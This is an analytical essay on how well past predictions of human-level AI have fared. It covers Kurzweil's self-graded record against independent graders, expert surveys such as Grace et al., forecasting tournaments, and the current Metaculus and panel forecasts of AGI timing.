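A list of expired dates leaves out the opposite mistake of predicting that machines will never do a particular thing. That prediction has no deadline, so it fails only when a machine does that thing.

Douglas Hofstadter made this kind of error about chess, misjudging what a program would need to win. He guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program would beat every human player until programs had general intelligence. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov 18 years later. Simon and Newell's error was about timing, since they expected such a program too soon.

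Kurzweil recalled a Stanford conference where many of the AI experts thought no machine would ever pass the Turing test. Machines have since passed a five-minute version, but whether one can pass the version in his bet is still unsettled.

Some philosophers have argued that human-level AI is impossible in principle. John Lucas made this case in 1961 using a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. For any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, one can write a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". The system cannot prove it, but a person can see that it is true, so Lucas concluded that no machine could equal a human mind.

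Lucas argued that machines cannot match human minds because a consistent logical system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, while a person can see that the sentence is true. According to Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), this argument has to assume that a real program on a real computer behaves more like a perfect logical system than like a person. Nobody has written down a Gödel sentence for a human being, so nobody knows whether people would recognize their own. People also hold contradictory beliefs without their reasoning collapsing. Armstrong and Sotala thought the argument supported only a weaker prediction, that programmers would have to deal with machines reasoning about themselves.

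Lucas's claim is about minds in general, so the AI proofs of 2026 refute it only if it is taken to mean that machines would always trail mathematicians.

Armstrong and Sotala made a similar slip in 2012. They used the Riemann hypothesis to show that nobody can foresee insights, but remarked that its age hinted it was probably not about to be solved. Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's models 14 years later. Armstrong and Sotala had hedged the remark, and their main point still holds, because hardly anyone in 2012 would have predicted that proof.

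### What researchers found when they collected the predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular beliefs about forecasts of human-level AI, using a database of 257 AI predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had assembled. The predictions went back to the 1950s, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

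The first belief is that forecasts always place AI about twenty years away. That is near enough to make the work sound important, but far enough that the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check. Of the 95 predictions studied, 34 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, more than in any other range. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern, which the researchers took as a sign that newer forecasts might share the old biases.

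Their evidence gives only weak support for the habit. A third of forecasts could fall in a ten-year band because many people honestly believed AI was two decades off. The comparison with failed forecasts is also skewed toward short-range predictions, because a prediction made in 1990 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012.

The predictions don't generally fit the other belief, that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, called this the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same data, shows a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait, which is practically zero. Kurzweil's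 prediction does fit the law, since he was born in 1948 and would be 81 in 2029.

The paper's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. The paper's 62 "expert" predictions were those labelled "expert authority" in a column for how each person had reached the prediction. A researcher who gave an argument for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the Life journalist, counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

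Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again by what they did:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but the people trying to build general intelligence were clearly among the most optimistic. The table doesn't show whether this is because they know more about it or because people who think it is close are more likely to choose that work.

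AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and statements that were not about general AI. In the cleaned data, all six forecasts made before 1980 predicted a shorter wait for general AI than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of that would be one-half to the sixth power, or 1.6%. The early optimism was therefore probably not due to chance, at least among those six.

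Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, concluded that early optimism about AI was less common than people remember. A 1970s survey of computer scientists supports this. It covered about ten times as many people as the public forecasts from before 1980, and most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014. People who volunteer a date in public tend to have something exciting to say. In AI Impacts' comparison, the dates in public statements were about a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people.

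Kurzweil's date is an exception to the twenty-year pattern. It was 30 years away when he published it, and he has kept it with three years left. Armstrong and Sotala used his Turing test prediction as an example of a forecast clear enough for anyone to check as written.

### How Kurzweil graded himself

Kurzweil has often cited his record as a reason to trust his forecasts. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. He judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86%, the figure his admirers usually quote.

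Ray Kurzweil counted a prediction from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two, arguing that the book made predictions by decade, not by year. One prediction he rated this way was a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion calculations a second. The fastest machine in 2010 ran at about an eighth of that speed, but IBM was building one that would reach the predicted speed in 2012.

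Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to 2029. In a film he was making, a computer character called Ramona fails the Turing test that year, so Kapor wins the bet, but she passes in 2033. Kurzweil conceded that Kapor would be entitled to the money in that case, but said his own vision would still be "essentially correct" because his critics thought he was wrong by centuries.

That was a fair reply to people who expected human-level AI to take centuries, but it is a poor standard now that much of the argument is between people who expect it in 2027 and people who expect it in the 2030s. A difference of four years can decide who was right. The allowance had also grown from a year or two for gadgets to four years for the Turing test, and he gave no upper limit.

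### How outsiders graded him

Armstrong tried the same exercise with independent judges and published the results as *Assessing Kurzweil*. He split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a scale of true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Other volunteers, organized through the website Youtopia, also rated them. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, on which 34 assessors made 3,078 judgments.

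| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | Right | Undecided or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

For the volunteers, "right" and "wrong" include the weak ratings. Half of all the judgments about 2019 were a flat "false".

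Part of the gap comes from how each grader divided the text. IEEE Spectrum examined an earlier count in which Kurzweil listed 108 predictions and called 89 entirely correct. Graders have counted 108, 147 and 172 predictions in the same chapter. One of Armstrong's assessors gave an example of how splitting affects the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The assessor marked the first half false and the second true, so a wrong prediction about roads counted as half right.

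The volunteers came largely from an online forum with a strong interest in AI, so they were not a random sample, and some may not have known about obscure products that Kurzweil could cite. But they had no stake in the score, and two separate groups scored him far below 86%.

In the second exercise, reported in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, assessors had to ignore how easy a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true. A forecast of a major pandemic in 2018 would be false or weakly false, but a forecast of one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. Assessors also had to judge the world of 2019 and disregard the COVID-19 pandemic, which within months made remote meetings and lessons routine.

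The raters gave their highest rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. They all agreed that five predictions were false. Most of these were about virtual reality, including the prediction that a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch would be widely available.

Armstrong thought being right about half the time was respectable for such specific ten-year forecasts. He called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator" with "very poor self-assessment". Whether he was acceptable depends on a comparison with other forecasters that nobody has made, because no one else wrote a similar list in 1999 for volunteers to grade.

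### Three predictions graded in full

Kurzweil's 1999 book predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as wristwatches, rings and earrings. Kurzweil graded this correct, citing iPods clipped to sleeves, phones in shirt pockets, computers in hearing aids and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Hearing aids and a few sports watches fit his wording, but a phone in a pocket does not, because it isn't built into the clothing. On an ordinary reading the prediction was weakly false in 2009, though smartwatches later made part of it true.

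He also predicted that people would create most text by dictating to speech-recognition software, although they would still use keyboards. He graded this prediction "partially correct", yet conceded that dictation did not account for the majority of text and that good dictation for phones had reached the market only in late 2009. The main claim was false, though people did still use keyboards.

The third example is the translating telephone, which lets an English speaker hear English while a Japanese speaker on the same call hears Japanese. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would commonly use it "for many language pairs". He acknowledged that nobody could buy one as of June 2009. A Spanish-English phone app called Jibbigo came out that October, and other languages followed in 2010. He called the prediction "essentially correct".

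Elsewhere in the same document, he assessed a prediction that hearing people would commonly use machines that translate speech in real time, and graded it "correct", again citing Jibbigo. The two grades conflict, because one app cannot have made the same technology both almost common and common. In both cases Kurzweil treated a product's release as widespread use, which is the most frequent reason his grades run high. The forecast itself was good, though, because such apps became ordinary about a decade later.

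Some of his predictions came true even when read strictly. He foresaw that portable computers would outnumber desktops and that people would download books, music and films to devices they carried around. Other correct predictions were too easy to deserve much credit, such as that the growing intelligence of computers would stir interest in philosophy.

### From gadgets to general intelligence

Even a fair score for the 2009 predictions would be weak evidence about the 2029 prediction. Many of the 147 predictions follow from one assumption, that computers would keep getting smaller, cheaper and better connected. If that holds, dozens of them come true together, so 115 successes are much weaker evidence of good judgment than 115 independent ones would be. Most of the predictions also concerned how fast people would adopt devices that existed in some form in 1999, whereas nobody had a working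 prototype of a general intelligence.

His most relevant predictions are about machines doing mental work. In his 1990 book he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" may explain why he was nearly right. Grind is progress that comes from steady effort and money, and people forecast it fairly well. Chess programs improved largely by searching more moves as computers got faster.

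Armstrong and Sotala objected that forecasting human-level AI from computing power works only if more effort and resources can solve the remaining problem without new insights, and that forecasters often fail to show this. Kurzweil addressed the point in part, since he expected brain science to supply the insights. Large-scale training has since solved more of the problem than most skeptics expected, but AI still has trouble judging what research is worth doing, and fixing that may take something other than scale.

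He predicted dictation and translating phones for 2009, about ten years too early. In 2020, a reader who reviewed his predictions for 2019 thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Several of the software predictions, such as live captions and translation in ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. His better record on software is mildly encouraging for the 2029 prediction, which is mainly about software.

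Readers of the 2019 results proposed two ways to correct Kurzweil's 2029 date, but both adjusted dates are guesses because his earlier predictions show no consistent error. If he is always ten years early, human-level AI arrives in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, his 30 years become 60 and the date is 2059. Armstrong doubted that any single correction would work. Another reader looked for a pattern in the ratings that might explain which predictions failed, and the strongest one accounted for only 14% of the variation.

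A better test is whether events that a forecaster considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Kurzweil's list can't be tested this way because he gave no probabilities. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) found that most old long-range forecasts also lacked probabilities and were worded too vaguely to judge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. All the forecasts of human-level AI that have clearly failed so far named too early a date, because a forecast that is too late can't be shown to be wrong until the machine exists.

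## How surveys and forecasting tournaments have done

Forecasts of smaller milestones, such as test scores and company revenues, can be checked on a fixed date and can prove too high or too low. Since 2016, researchers have collected many of these forecasts, along with predicted dates for human-level AI. Over that time, forecasting groups' dates for human-level AI have moved closer to Kurzweil's, and most groups have underestimated progress on the smaller milestones.

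### Dates from AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer gave this a 50% chance by some point between 2040 and 2050. Katja Grace has since worked on three surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Those surveys set a higher bar, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the two most recent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, which asked about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

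| Survey | People | Year by which they gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | four groups of experts | 2040 to 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

Until 2022, the forecast date for HLMI was not getting closer. Zhang's team also resurveyed 49 people who had answered in 2016. As a group, they gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 three years later. With so few people the change could be random, but it does not suggest growing confidence.

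The forecast date then moved 13 years closer between the last two surveys, which were little more than a year apart. ChatGPT came out in that time. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but the larger sample doesn't explain the shift, because the newly included researchers held much the same views as the others.

Each person gives three points, for instance the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's points and average the curves:

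F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to HLMI arriving by year t, and the published date is the year in which F reaches one half. The 2047 date therefore depends on everyone's answers, from those who expect HLMI within a few years to those who expect it in centuries, and may differ from what a typical researcher thinks. Every fitted curve also rises to 100% eventually, so the method cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

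The combined curve from 2023 reached 10% in 2027, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts the 25% point at about 2032. Researchers as a group therefore gave HLMI a 10% to 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. They would presumably have given Kurzweil's AGI, which leaves out physical work, a higher chance. His date was earlier than most of them expected, but not a fringe view.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of that size since. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called it the most recent large survey, when its answers were more than two years old.

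### How the wording of a question moves the date

The researchers surveyed in 2023 also forecast the full automation of labor, which covers every occupation, while HLMI covers every task. They gave it an even chance by 2116, 69 years after their date for HLMI. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The two dates seem inconsistent. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could do the surgeon's job. The instructions for both questions were to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

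Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only people answering the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain some delay, but hardly seven decades. The other difference seems more important. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought about calming a frightened patient or rewiring an old house will probably give a later date than someone who has thought about "every task" in the abstract.

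Smaller changes in how a question is asked also matter. The researchers gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group's answers put an even chance of HLMI in 2040, and the second group's put it in 2057. That 17-year gap is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Kurzweil's date is 11, 18, 28 or 87 years earlier than that of "the experts", depending on the answer chosen from a single survey. The shift in answers over time is more trustworthy because the questions' wording hardly changed. Even the later of the two HLMI answers from 2023, at 34 years away, was closer than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

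### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. They stopped updating on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 questions out of 172 that have resolved. On four of them, which concerned AI, these are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

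| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by much more. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, however. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and on average neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Superforecasters usually assume that things change slowly, which seems to have hurt their AI forecasts.

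The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts in the field 9%. The experts' figure is weak evidence because it came from only five people, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute. A wider group of 12 to 15 experts gave 3%. Relying on Bostrom's opinion makes the question easy to settle, but he could set the bar for AGI higher or lower than other people would.

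Superforecasters gave answers about AGI that are difficult to reconcile. In the tournament, they gave about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a questionnaire afterward, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The questionnaire defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or that changed the world just as much, and Bostrom might accept a weaker standard. The conditions also differed, since the superforecasters had spent months discussing the tournament questions and had no incentive to get the questionnaire right.

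Published researchers made similar mistakes in forecasting particular tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2022 they did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023, when AI could arguably already do this, they estimated 2025.

### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

People who already thought AI was moving fast were much better at forecasting its test scores. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked the public to forecast several measures of AI for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the answers from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had worked or studied in AI, mostly for five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

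| Measure | When forecasters answered | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
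| combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two of the five tests, somewhat too high on one, and too low on the other two. Their revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave them a figure for OpenAI that was already four months old. But even if they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, the fastest growth many of them had in mind, they would have forecast only $19 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. They greatly overestimated how many Americans would be worried.

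The revenue result is the most informative number in the table. Customers paid about twice as much for these systems as a group of enthusiasts had predicted. Revenue also avoids a common objection to test scores, which is that companies train their systems to do well on tests, so a high score may not show that a system is useful for work.

Ajeya Cotra made her forecasts for 2026 harder to satisfy by training for a test. In January she described two tasks in each of five areas, an easier one that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she gave their status as of 13 August:

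| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| playing games | Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old: done | Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice: not yet |
| logistics | organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests: unclear | organize a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not |
| video | a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph: close | a film of over ten minutes, good enough for a festival: not yet |
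| designing games | a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | an excellent ten-hour text adventure: not yet |
| mathematics | the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | a paper fit for a top journal: done in spirit |

Her probabilities implied an expected five of the ten milestones by the end of December. By mid-August, about five-eighths of the way through the year, four had been reached, roughly 30% ahead of an even pace. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than she had predicted. She hesitated over the journal paper because AI's mathematics was good enough but its writing might not be. The autumn's results, including the Riemann hypothesis, have removed any doubt about the mathematics.

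AI progressed much faster in mathematics than Cotra had forecast, but not in event planning. She thought AI's weak reliability and judgment would be a serious handicap in a project as large as a wedding, and reasoned that she would have heard if an AI had planned one from start to finish.

When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, many people accused him of falling for company hype. He scored his forecasts in October 2026 and found that his numbers for what AI would do by the end of the year were too low.

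### The expert panel and its unusual question

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. The panel's early results repeat the pattern. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved about a year after the paper. If the chance were the same each year, a 60% chance by 2040 would imply only about a 6% chance in the first year.

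AI also nearly reached one of the panel's year-end forecasts before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record at the start was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a result of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

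In the same round, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, using one of the most demanding definitions in any survey. In every occupation that is not mainly physical, the AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Kurzweil's educated person would fail that standard in nearly every occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor it replaces.

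The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but a year of 2047.

The median year of 2050 applies only if the event happens this century, and the median probability of that was 80%. Together they give a rough overall chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, by 2039. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The panel's implied chance by the end of 2029 is well below 20%.

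Asking about future agreement lets the institute score people's forecasts even though AGI has no agreed test. But it makes each expert predict colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. An expert who thinks AI will meet the definition in 2035, but that half of the panel will dispute this until 2040, should answer 2040. The question is closer to Kurzweil's 2026 version of his forecast, in which "everyone will accept" AGI by 2029, than to his 2024 definition.

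In an earlier question of this type, from the panel's first round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then pick each as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An expert who thought rapid progress had no chance, but was sure that a fifth of the panel would pick it anyway, should have answered 20%.

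The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point, and its *Introducing LEAP* now states the result as a forecast of how panelists will vote. The correction could not fix the answers, because nobody knows how many experts had also read the question as asking for a probability. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, with AI handling half of all day-long freelance programming jobs and robots loading dishwashers in some homes, so people who expected less had no suitable option. The AGI question from 2026 avoids the first problem by asking for a probability.

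### Where the forecasts stand now

The other groups expect AGI much sooner than the panel does, and they mean different things by it.

| Group | Date of forecast | What must happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| the panel's experts | April–May 2026 | most panelists agree that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| the panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | the same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
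| Metaculus | about July 2026 | one system meets four conditions, including robotic skills | median of November 2030 |
| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters | January 2023 | AI passes a hostile Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 |

The Metaculus median fell from around 2070 in 2020 to about 2040 in October 2022 and 2031 by early 2025. It rose to 2033 by February 2026, then fell to 8 November 2030 on the page of Metaculus questions from the summer. The range around it still runs from March 2028 to October 2036. A separate question about "weakly general" AI, which has easier conditions, stood at September 2027.

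The Metaculus definition does not match Kurzweil's well. According to 80,000 Hours, it is too strict because it includes general robotic abilities, and too loose because it does not require the system to work independently for long periods or come up with new scientific ideas. A machine could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most jobs people do from home. The 2030 date therefore supports Kurzweil's prediction less than it seems to. The forecasters are also volunteers with an unusual interest in AI.

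Samotsvety's forecast is nearly four years old. In 2022 the group gave AGI a 32% chance within twenty years, and by January 2023 it gave about the same chance by 2030. Only three months earlier, the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament had put the chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030 at 1%. Some of that difference comes from the definitions and some from the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts. Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely, though people who study AI closely may do so because they already think it is important.

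### What the errors say about general ability

With a few exceptions, such as on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing software faults, groups forecasting AI's near-term progress have underestimated it. People who expected AGI late were often among those who underestimated it most. Their AGI dates may also be too late, but these errors don't prove it.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate about the end of 2025 than people who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was unrelated to how dangerous people thought AI and other threats were in the long run. Good short-range forecasters seem to disagree about the long range as much as bad ones do.

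One reason is that people can agree about test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how well high scores predict the ability to do real work. If Erdil is right, a forecaster could underestimate scores on every benchmark for ten years and still correctly predict when AGI arrives.

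Test questions also favor machines. Cotra noted that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI, so she did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events. Not every real-world forecast was too low, as her forecast about AI planning weddings shows. But forecasters were too slow on AI companies' revenue and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, neither of which is a test score.

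Counting from May 2026, the panel's conditional date of 2050 is about 24 years away, and the end of 2029 is less than four. If AI progresses 40% faster than the panel expects, which is in the middle of the range Cotra found for her own forecasts, the 24 years shrink to about 17 and the date becomes about 2043. For the panel's AGI to arrive by the end of 2029, progress would have to be more than six times as fast as expected. Nothing in the record of resolved forecasts suggests an error that large, although the panel answered before the summer's advances in mathematics.

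The same adjustment makes a real difference to the Metaculus forecast. Its median in July was a little over four years away, so progress only a quarter faster than expected would bring it into 2029. But this may be double counting, since many of those forecasters have already moved their dates because of earlier surprises. AGI by 2029 is therefore close to an even bet under the Metaculus definition and very unlikely under the panel's. Much of that difference comes from what each group requires before it calls something AGI.

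### Forecasts that change what they predict

No group has a track record on AGI itself, as Sarma and colleagues emphasize in their review for RAND, because it is a single event that has not happened. AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting. For superforecasters it is the other way around, and there is no evidence on how to weight the two. (Language models drafted most of the review under the researchers' direction, and the researchers had to remove invented citations from the drafts, which is a fair sample of what AI could and could not do at the end of 2025.)

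Forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, but the semiconductor industry adopted it as a schedule, and companies invested to keep up with it because they expected their rivals to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An early forecast for AGI can similarly speed up its arrival by attracting money and talented people, or delay it by persuading governments to slow companies down. A late forecast may discourage investment or leave people unprepared. Because forecasters and people at AI companies belong to overlapping social circles, several early forecasts that look independent may share the same mistake.

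Sarma and colleagues would rather have governments prepare for a range of dates than argue over one. Defense planners plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Similarly, an agency could write a plan for AGI in 2028 without believing that it is likely, and decide in advance what evidence would put the plan into effect. Two of the triggers Sarma and colleagues propose are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Public models were still short of the first in November 2026, when their longest time horizon on METR's tasks was 27 hours, less than a working week.

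The right time to act depends on the decision. Security officials need to act when a dangerous ability first appears in a laboratory, which may be long before most experts agree that AGI exists. An employment ministry can wait to see which jobs are changing, because retraining programs for the wrong occupations waste money. If the date is 2029, both have about three years, and the security officials may have less.
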